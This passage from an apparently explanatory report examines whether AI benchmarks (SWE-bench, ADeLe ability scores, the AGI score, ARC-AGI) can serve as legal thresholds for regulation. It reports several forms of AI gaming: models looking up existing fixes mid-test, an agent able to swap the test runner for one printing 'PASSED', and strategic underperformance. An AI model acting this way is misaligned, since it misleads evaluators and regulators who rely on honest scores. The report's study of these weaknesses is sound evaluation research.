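Models could also look up the answers during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding company Cursor, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had found the existing fix, usually on the public web and sometimes in the project's own stored history. When both sources were blocked, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Opus 4.8 had looked up about 400 fixes but had only about 100 fewer successes when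 it could not look them up, so it could apparently have solved most of those problems without help. A private test set would prevent this only if the fixes were private too. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the public tasks. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers checked the tasks that automated audits had flagged. For each corrected description, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the problem from the new text alone. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. It also cut off internet access and moved the grading to a fresh copy of the software, because an agent could otherwise replace the program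 that runs the tests with one that prints "PASSED".

On the repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems scored 87.2%, so the corrected benchmark was already close to saturation. Opus 5 may have had a small advantage, since it was one of two models whose failures Dan and colleagues used to look for faulty tasks. Like any saturated benchmark, the new version suits a fixed threshold better than one that moves with the best models. On the 51 hardest tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each task is worth about two percentage points, so a single remaining fault could move a model across a threshold. Esposito and Zhang expected that as benchmarks age, their useful information would end up in a few hard questions that have not leaked.

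### Tests written in private

OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experts write from scratch. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks that don't come from any real project's history, with hand-written tests that check what the software does rather than how it is written. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) also uses original tasks, and its experts write a marking scheme for each. Models have no existing fix to remember or look up, at least while such a benchmark is new.

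GDPval goes further by having professionals write its tasks in private and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole, so a good solution doesn't fail because a function has the wrong name. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources. The grading also relies on judgment, which would give a developer grounds to contest a grade if a legal duty depended on it.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That 20-point gap separates the leading models much better than SWE-bench does. But if a regulator had set a threshold of 20% in 2025, thinking that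 level of ability was far off, three models would have passed it about a year later.

Keeping the test set private also prevents only one of the at least five kinds of contamination identified in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026). Another kind happens during a run, such as when a model finds an answer online, and is visible mainly to whoever ran the test. A regulator would therefore need to see records of the runs before accepting developers' scores, or else run the tests itself.

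### Two wider critiques

SWE-bench's problems are typical, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024. The reviewers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission service that commissioned the basket of benchmarks. They found complaints about poor documentation, contamination, gaming, and tests that don't measure what their names suggest. They also describe commercial pressure to chase high scores, and note that developers can program models to underperform. They want benchmarks to meet the same standards of transparency and fairness as the AI systems being tested, and they urge policymakers to use benchmarks with caution.

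The review collected only papers mainly about the failings of benchmarks, so it can show how benchmarks fail but not how often. Many of the failings have remedies. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends checking whether source material was already public, building in tests for contamination and keeping some questions private. It also warns that even honest developers will gradually fit their methods to any popular benchmark, which no checklist can prevent.

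Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, think regulators should not rely on benchmark scores. They contrast benchmarks with car crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h will withstand one at 50, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so passing one test doesn't guarantee how a model will behave in another situation. To demonstrate this, they gave 11 models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as capital letters and punctuation. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20%. Like Wang and colleagues, they would instead regulate how AI is used, with human oversight for risky uses such as medical diagnosis and clear warnings for the rest.

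This is a strong argument against using a benchmark to certify that a model is safe, since a single harmful answer can matter however many requests the model refuses. Using a benchmark to trigger regulation requires less evidence. A model that repairs 400 unfamiliar programs can program, even if it does worse when the punctuation in its prompts changes. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model can't program, since poor testing can produce one. A regulator could reasonably use a clean high score to bring a model under the law, but should require several wordings and a serious attempt at elicitation before using a low score to exempt it.

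## Scoring abilities instead of tasks

If a law names a benchmark whose questions later leak or turn out to be faulty, the regulator has to find a replacement and decide which score on the new test matches the old threshold. The regulator could avoid this by setting the threshold for an ability, such as logical reasoning, and treating the questions as interchangeable ways of measuring it.

To do this, examiners rate how much of each ability a question demands. Finding the one invoice among 300 that a company paid twice takes a lot of attention but little reasoning, so it might rate 4 for attention and 1 for reasoning. A short logic puzzle might rate 1 for attention and 4 for reasoning. If the invoice question leaks, examiners can replace it with another that has the same ratings, without changing what a threshold of level 4 in attention means.

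### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Scoring abilities requires first deciding which ones to rate. Several proposals start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are organized. Psychologists developed it over decades by giving people many tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people do well. For example, people who are good at repeating a list of digits also tend to be good at repeating a list of words, which suggests that both tests rely on short-term memory. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Many widely used intelligence tests follow this structure.

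Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, summarize the main objections to the theory. Some researchers think it relies too heavily on factor analysis and oversimplifies how people think. Rival theories leave more room for creativity, practical problem solving and emotional intelligence. The number of abilities is also unsettled. Burden and colleagues count ten broad abilities in the latest version, while *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses a list of 16 that includes smell and touch.

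In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team, which develops a method for rating the demands of questions, explains a further problem with applying factor analysis to machines. The analysis can only find abilities that vary among the test takers. If every current model can read English, reading can't explain why one scores higher than another, so the analysis won't detect it, even though every question requires it. Human abilities keep much the same structure from one generation to the next, but developers replace AI models every few months. Studies of language models have accordingly found one, two or three underlying factors, depending on the models and tests. The same problem weakens the case for using principal component analysis, a similar method, in Hobbhahn and colleagues' basket of benchmarks.

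The alternative is to choose the abilities in advance, using psychology as a guide, and then check whether they help predict what models can do. The list then doesn't depend on a changing group of models, but the experts who draw it up have more influence over the result.

### The Joint Research Centre framework

Burden and colleagues wrote their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published it in the same collection as the basket of benchmarks. Their framework turns the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model into something examiners can measure. It is for the Act's basic tier, whereas the basket was for the upper tier. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* is a conference version of the same work.

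The study takes 14 abilities that earlier researchers had adapted from human psychology for AI and reduces them to four domains, to save developers effort.

| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Attention and search | Finding the relevant items in a stream of information |
| Comprehension and compositional expression | Understanding ideas and expressing them |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalizing from examples, instructions or demonstrations |
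| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Working with numbers and rules to reach conclusions |

Burden and colleagues left out ten abilities, including vision, hearing, movement, memory, planning and social understanding. They say a different selection may be defensible. Leaving out movement makes sense, since a model can be very general without a body. Leaving out planning is harder to justify, because a model needs it for any long project.

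Before scoring, the examiners exclude models, such as chess engines, that can't take instructions for varied tasks. They test each remaining model in the medium that suits it best, so a model that reasons well in text doesn't lose marks because it can't process audio.

The scoring uses ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels. A language model rates the demands of each question using detailed written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked these ratings. The ADeLe battery contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and a model that answers them once gets a score for every ability.

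To measure logical reasoning at level 3, the examiners discard every question that demands more than level 3 of any other ability, because a model might fail such a question for the other reason. They then work out the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly, and repeat this for each level. An imaginary model might produce these results:

| Demand level | Correct answers |
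|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 5 | 15% |

The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which is about 3.9 if we draw a straight line between its success rates at levels 3 and 4. The 50% rule is a convention from psychology and works well for comparing models. But the Act uses the word "competently", and few employers would call someone competent who got half the work wrong. If the regulator required 80% instead, the model's ability would be 2.7.

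In the last step, the regulator combines the four domain scores. It could take an ordinary average, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. It could also use the geometric or harmonic mean, which penalize weak domains more. A model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an ordinary average of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5. Another option is to set a pass mark for each domain and require, for example, three passes out of four.

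### Fifteen models and three thresholds

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models. DeepSeek made the distilled models in the table by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen on the outputs of its own larger model, R1.

| Model | Average score | Highest threshold passed (3.5, 4.0 or 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.0 |
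| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | 3.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | None |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 2.63 | None |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.35 | None |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | None |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.61 | None |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | None |
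| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | None |

Eight models pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The type of average makes no difference at these thresholds, because none of the 15 models has very uneven scores across abilities. Which models pass therefore depends almost entirely on the threshold, which Burden and colleagues leave to the authorities.

They do write favorably of 4.0, which they think captures the models that users and experts intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o scores 3.90, or slightly less with the other two averages, so it fails, while the distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes. Most people would probably call GPT-4o the more general of the two, since it can handle images and speech as well as text. The framework gives no credit for extra media, and none of its four domains covers factual knowledge, where large models usually beat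 small ones. Both choices favor a small model that has learned to reason well.

A cutoff of 3.8 would cover GPT-4o but still leave out the largest Llama model. Meta trained that model with about 4 × 10^25 operations, well above the compute threshold for the Act's upper tier. But with a cutoff of 3.8 or 4.0, the model would not count as general-purpose, so the upper tier would not apply to it either.

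The scores conflict most with the Act at the bottom of the table. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters is large enough to count as general under Recital 98, but it scores only 1.61. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover 12 of the other 14 models, all but Davinci-002 and Babbage-002. With a threshold of 3.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo would not count as general-purpose, although it belongs to the family of models behind the first version of ChatGPT.

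Burden and colleagues worry that a low threshold would cover too many models. But the basic tier's duties are light, so covering a weak model by mistake does little harm. Their data also suggest that a threshold between 2.85 and 3.63 would be better than 4.0. No model scores in that gap, so any threshold there covers the same eight models, and a small measurement error wouldn't change the result. However, the gap may close as developers release more models.

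The study is also not entirely clear about how many scores go into the average. It lists four domains but divides comprehension and expression into two parts, and reasoning into two more, which makes six scales. Suppose a model scores 4.5 in attention and in abstraction, and 3.5 on each of the other four scales. It passes with an average of 4.0 over the four domains, but fails with 3.8 over the six scales. The result therefore depends on what counts as one ability, and task lists have the same problem with what counts as one task.

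### Levels that almost nobody reaches

A score of 4.0 means little to a legislator, so Burden and colleagues propose tying the levels to human performance. A question at level l would be one that a share of

1 / 10^l

of people can answer. One person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a thousand at level 3, and one in 100,000 at level 5. On this scale, GPT-4o would get half marks on questions that one person in about 8,000 can answer.

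They have not yet done the calibration, so the scores in the table come from the rubrics alone. They also call level 3 "intermediate", which is odd because only one person in a thousand can answer a question at that level. Either the rubrics are more lenient than the formula, or the thresholds are far above what "competent" means in the Act.

The lower levels are easy to check with a few dozen people answering a few hundred questions per domain. But at level 5, even a test of 100,000 people would have a 37% chance of including nobody who could answer. Burden and colleagues suggest measuring the middle levels and extending the curve upward, using language models to pick out the hardest questions, and giving those questions to specialists. If five of 50 specialists answer a question correctly, it is clearly answerable, but the regulator still doesn't know what share of the public could answer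 it.

A model's score also depends on which people the scale is based on. Suppose one person in ten is a graduate, and only graduates can answer a particular question. If one member of the public in 10,000 can answer it, so can one graduate in 1,000. The question is then at level 4 on a scale for the public and level 3 on a scale for graduates. If every question shifted like this, all 15 models would lose a point, and a threshold of 4.0 would cover only o1. A law would therefore have to specify the reference population as well as the threshold.

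These difficulties matter less for the basic tier than for a test of the most advanced models. If the regulator set its threshold around level 2, it could calibrate that part of the scale with ordinary volunteers and would not need to define level 5 precisely.

### Predicting results on unseen tasks

The best evidence for ADeLe, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, comes from a test of its predictions. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, matching a model's abilities with a task's demands makes it possible to predict how the model will do on new tasks. The researchers trained a program to make such predictions from the demand ratings, then tested it on tasks it had not seen.

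The ADeLe Team measured the program's accuracy with AUROC, which is the probability that the program gave a question the model answered correctly a better chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On unseen tasks, the published figures for the 15 models range from 0.73 to 0.85 and average 0.80. For new questions from familiar tasks, the average is about 0.82. Burden and colleagues write that ADeLe routinely reached 0.85 or higher, but on unseen tasks it reached 0.85 only when predicting GPT-4o's results.

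An AUROC of 0.80 means that the program puts one pair in five in the wrong order, which is too inaccurate to decide an individual case. It is still good evidence that the ratings reflect more than the particular questions in the battery and lose little accuracy when the tasks change, and there is no such evidence for scores on SWE-bench Verified.

However, the prediction program uses 18 abilities, including knowledge of several sciences, while the legal framework averages four domains. The result supports rating questions by their demands but doesn't show that the four-domain average measures generality. All four people behind the framework helped develop ADeLe, so an independent test would be valuable.

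A regulator could also use the ratings to check what a benchmark measures before writing it into a rule. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks measure with what their designers claimed. For nine of them, including tests built from the LSAT and SAT, it found no overlap between the abilities the designers claimed to measure and those that, by the team's criteria, the questions measured.

### The AGI score

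*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the human theory. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts human tests to measure ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
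| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The score would sort some cases well as a legal trigger, though Hendrycks and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. Speech recognition is worth four points, so a model that only transcribes speech, the Commission's example of a narrow model, could not score much higher than that. A threshold of 20% would exclude it and cover GPT-4. A threshold near 100%, where the definition puts AGI, would take effect far too late for any of the laws discussed so far.

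The equal weights have drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could collect nine points for speed while remembering nothing from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the ordinary average, in which a high score for one ability can hide the absence of another. With a geometric mean, GPT-4 would score zero and GPT-5 would fall from 57% to zero, because neither stores long-term memories. By contrast, the choice of average hardly affected the Joint Research Centre's 15 models. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside it.

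Other researchers have used the same theory but chosen very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a model with full marks in every mental ability but no body would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues left physical abilities out. Neither choice is a mistake, but a developer could reasonably ask why its legal duties should depend on one rather than the other.

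There is also disagreement about which aids a model may use during testing. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and external search as workarounds that hide a weak memory. A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, asks why step-by-step written reasoning should not count as a workaround too, since GPT-5 could use it during the tests. If a model can plan a cyberattack with a notebook and a search engine, it doesn't matter to a regulator that its memory would be poor without them. A score that ignores such aids may describe a model's unaided abilities well but still be a poor guide to what people can do with it. Burden and colleagues propose specifying the tools in advance and giving every model the same ones, which suits a legal test better.

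Abilities are difficult to separate in practice. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that the top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they receive the puzzles as text instead of pictures. The gap probably reflects weak visual perception more than poor reasoning. ADeLe tries to address this problem by discarding questions that place higher demands on abilities other than the one being measured, but the AGI score has no equivalent rule.

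Hendrycks and colleagues describe a collection of tasks for people to assess by hand, using the best tests available at the time, instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes the definition harder to train for and slower to go out of date, but two graders can reach different totals. The researchers accept this, though it would invite appeals if a legal duty depended on the result. The project's official website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

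### Old problems in a shorter list

A list of abilities fixes the worst fault of task counting. The Drafter, the imaginary system that can only write about economic policy, got credit for twelve tasks because the task list divided its work so finely. Under ADeLe, twelve versions of the same work make the same demands, so they can't raise its score. The Bundle would also fail, since its ten programs could answer only a tiny part of a battery of 16,000 varied questions. People can still argue about the list, but it has four or ten abilities instead of thousands of tasks, and the abilities don't change whenever a new product appears. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can quietly drop an ability from Hendrycks and colleagues' list after seeing how a particular system did.

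The regulator can replace questions and keep the same scale only if the ratings stay consistent. A language model assigns the ratings, and the regulator will eventually want to use a newer one. If the new model rated every question half a level higher, every tested model's ability score would also rise by half a level, and the number of models above 4.0 would go from four to eight even though none had improved. The regulator would have to keep a set of old questions and check that the new model's ratings of them match the old ratings.

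Contamination remains a problem, because the battery consists of questions from existing benchmarks. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions at level 4, and a fifth of them leak into its training data. It then answers all of the leaked questions and 40% of the others, or 52% in total, so its ability appears to have reached level 4. Strategic underperformance can lower a score instead, and the distilled model at 4.13 would need to lose only a little to fall below 4.0. ADeLe offers some protection, since a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones will look suspicious, but a model that fails only the hard questions will just look weaker.

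Developers would also have to finish training a model and run the test to find out whether the law covered them. Within the Llama family, scores rise with size, from 1.61 at one billion parameters to 3.73 at 405 billion. But the distilled model with 7 billion parameters scores 3.68, almost as high as the Llama model 58 times its size.

A low score on either scale also doesn't show that a model is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to design a pandemic pathogen might arrive before AGI does, and such a model could be weak in most of the ten abilities.

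Breadth across abilities also differs from the capacity to handle something new, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes. One of Burden and colleagues' four domains is learning and abstraction, but they measure it with questions from existing benchmarks, which a model may have seen in training. In the AGI score, on-the-spot reasoning and storing new memories are together worth 20 of the 100 points, so a system could reach 80% using only what it learned before the test.

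## The ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of novelty

AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns, not how much it already knows. ARC Prize quotes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors (what a system has built in at the start), experience (the practice it gets) and generalization difficulty (how far new tasks differ from what it has practiced).

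Suppose two programs learn a new card game, and each ends up winning 80% of the time. One needed ten million practice games, while the other needed only the rules and twenty games. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the quick learner is far more intelligent under Chollet's definition.

He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can "buy" it. ARC Prize argues that a developer can raise a system's skill at a chosen task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that the score then no longer shows how well the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. The Bundle, the imaginary set of ten single-task programs, is an extreme case because its makers did all the learning themselves.

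### Three versions of the test

Chollet put the definition into practice with a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually has three pairs of colored grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses a puzzle in which every grid is three cells by three and has one gray cell in each row. The gray cell's position determines the color of the whole row in the answer.

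The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually have by age four, such as objects, counting and simple shapes. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different logic, so nobody should be able to prepare for one in advance.

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs annual contests and has released two more versions.

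| Version | Released | What the test-taker does | Typical time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infers a rule from example grids | 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several steps or interacting rules | 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays an unfamiliar game without instructions | 8 minutes |

Since ARC-AGI-2, the foundation has kept two hidden sets of tasks. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which requires sending the tasks to the developers' servers, so some could leak. It uses the fully private set for the contest, where entries run without internet access. ARC-AGI-3 has 55 games in each hidden set and only 25 public games, which are easier and deliberately different. This makes the test hard to train for, but developers who want to know whether a legal threshold applies can practice only on the public games, which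 are a poor guide to the hidden ones.

### When two games count as different

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The player has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell, and gets no explanation of what they do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the early ones introduce ideas that the later ones combine.

A novelty test needs some way to tell whether its tasks really differ. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a check based on the length of computer programs. If L(A) and L(B) are the lengths of two programs that each solve one game, and L(AB) is the length of a single program that solves both, the games are probably too similar when

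L(AB) ≤ ½ × [L(A) + L(B)]

If the separate programs have 100 and 120 lines, the games fail the check when one program of 110 lines or fewer can solve both.

This gives regulators a way to decide whether two tasks are really one, which task lists lacked. The Drafter, the imaginary system credited with twelve tasks for writing about economic policy, would probably do badly, since a program that summarizes tax policy needs few changes to summarize trade policy.

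But the check is lenient. Two 100-line programs that share 90 lines can be combined into one of 110 lines. That is only 45% shorter than the 200 lines of the separate programs, so the games count as different. The check also can't flag a short game that is a fragment of a longer one. If the shortest solutions have 40 and 200 lines, the combined program would have to fit into 120 lines to be flagged, but the longer game alone needs 200. The check compares games only with one another, so it can't show whether a game resembles something in a model's training data. The designers also try to avoid similarities with existing video games, but the paper gives no measure for that.

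### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

The score depends on how many actions a system takes as well as on whether it wins. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system earns

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100% for systems that beat the human count. An unfinished level earns zero. The game's score is a weighted average of its level scores in which later levels count for more, and the final result is the average over all games. Here is a simplified game with three levels:

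| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 3.0 |

The weights add up to 6, so the system scores 4.5 out of 6, or 75%. Without the squaring, level 2 would have earned 50% and the total would have been 83%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalize systems that try actions more or less at random until something works.

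The human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps a game only if at least two of them finish it. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, though a typical person would score below 100%.

The formula is awkward to use in a legal trigger because very different systems can get the same score. The system in the example would have scored 25% if it had failed level 3, and so would a system that finished all three levels with twice as many actions as a person. The slower system is probably more capable, and for many dangerous tasks, taking twice as long would matter little. A regulator could address this by also looking at the share of games completed.

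Low scores are also hard to interpret. In a five-level game with weights from 1 to 5, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, using three times as many actions as a person, would score 0.7%.

### From under 1% to 100%

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20%. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, the best scores were still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. Scores then rose quickly as models began to reason step by step before answering. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, models without such reasoning scored 0% and reasoning models scored less than 10%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on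 ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

ARC-AGI-3 took only months. At its launch in March 2026, the best of the four models that the foundation tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 did no better, with 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. From September on, most of the leading models have two very different scores, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

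| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz put Fable 5.2 slightly lower, at 79%. ARC Prize doesn't state on its results page which harness produced Fable's 97.7%, but the other models' figures listed beside it match their adapted scores.

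ARC Prize is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

Each new version of ARC-AGI resets the scale. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A law with a threshold of 50% on "the current ARC-AGI test" would have covered a model with these scores until ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, and exempted it afterwards. Comparing models with a reference model would not have helped much, because all the leading models that the foundation tested at the launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

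### Which harness counts

The standard harness gives every model the same short instructions and no tools. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

The foundation originally published official scores only for models run without a specially designed harness. It wanted to measure how a general system handles new tasks, and scores achieved with a clever harness might instead reflect the ingenuity of the people who built it. OpenAI objected that the policy handicapped its models. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% because the official setup discarded its reasoning after every action, and OpenAI reported that changing two settings tripled its scores. In September, ARC Prize decided to publish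 results both with and without such harnesses.

The difference soon caused confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the new model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW made the same mistake in its own coverage. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase.

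A regulatory threshold of 75% would cover Fable 5.2 but exempt GPT-6.2 Astra if the standard harness were used, and would cover both with the adapted harness. Scores on the standard harness also depend on how long the model is set to reason. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's standard scores as 62.7% at maximum effort, 38.6% at medium, 17.5% at low and, oddly, 35.2% with no reasoning. A developer that wanted to stay below 50% could submit the model at medium effort. This would not work with the adapted harness, where Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

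Testing also costs far more than the roughly $1,000 per benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues thought reasonable. Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000 and its best adapted run about $19,000.

Harnesses also affect scores on the grid puzzles. Chollet and colleagues checked one from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without any change to the model. The harness had the model improve its answers repeatedly, and the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

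The foundation has good evidence that some of these gains are narrow. A team at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. Other harnesses seem to help more widely. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) has a model write a program that predicts how the game will behave, check it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games this way, compared with 58.7% in its ordinary coding harness. With the same method, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of 21 games in a separate collection of text games, up from 11.

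The standard harness is a fair way to compare models, but people will use whatever harness works best. It would be safer for a regulator to test with several harnesses and count the highest score, as long as none contains instructions written for these particular games.

### Narrow systems that pass and broad ones that fail

In the toy example at the start, the novelty test covered the Learner and left out the Bundle. Using the actual ARC-AGI-1 would have led to the opposite mistakes. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, less than 1% of the one billion parameters that the EU's AI Act associates with general models. It drafts an answer and then revises it up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, but it can only complete grids. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small model from scratch in an hour and a half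 on one graphics card and got almost the same ARC-AGI-1 score on the public puzzles.

Broad language models did worse for years. Suppose a law in early 2024 had covered every system that scored at least 40% on ARC-AGI-1. The best scores were then about 34%, so the law would have covered no language model, not even GPT-4, which could already translate, write programs and answer exam questions. It would later have covered Vakde's 67-cent model. In March 2026 the foundation still reported that language models without step-by-step reasoning did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

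Chollet's definition helps explain this because it measures learning "over a scope of tasks". The small networks may learn quite efficiently within a scope that contains only grid puzzles, but their score gives no information about tasks outside that scope, which matter most for a law about generality.

The small networks are easy to exclude. Burden and colleagues first rule out models that can't take instructions for varied tasks, and ARC Prize's main leaderboard focuses on general-purpose models for a similar reason. Covering GPT-4 would require a different test. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model depends on whether a model can competently do many distinct tasks, and GPT-4 could. Chollet might reply that the puzzles classified GPT-4 correctly, because it knew a great deal but was poor at learning anything new. That is a reasonable view of intelligence, but it differs from the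 EU's criterion.

Contest entries built around general models are harder to classify. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that uses an open Qwen model, compressed to run on limited hardware without internet access. Its agents record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out and save reusable programs. The entry scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in the contest's public rankings, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices together. A law with a 75% threshold would have to specify whether the duties fell on Frieder or on the developer of the Qwen model, which might score much lower on its own.

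### Models that know the format

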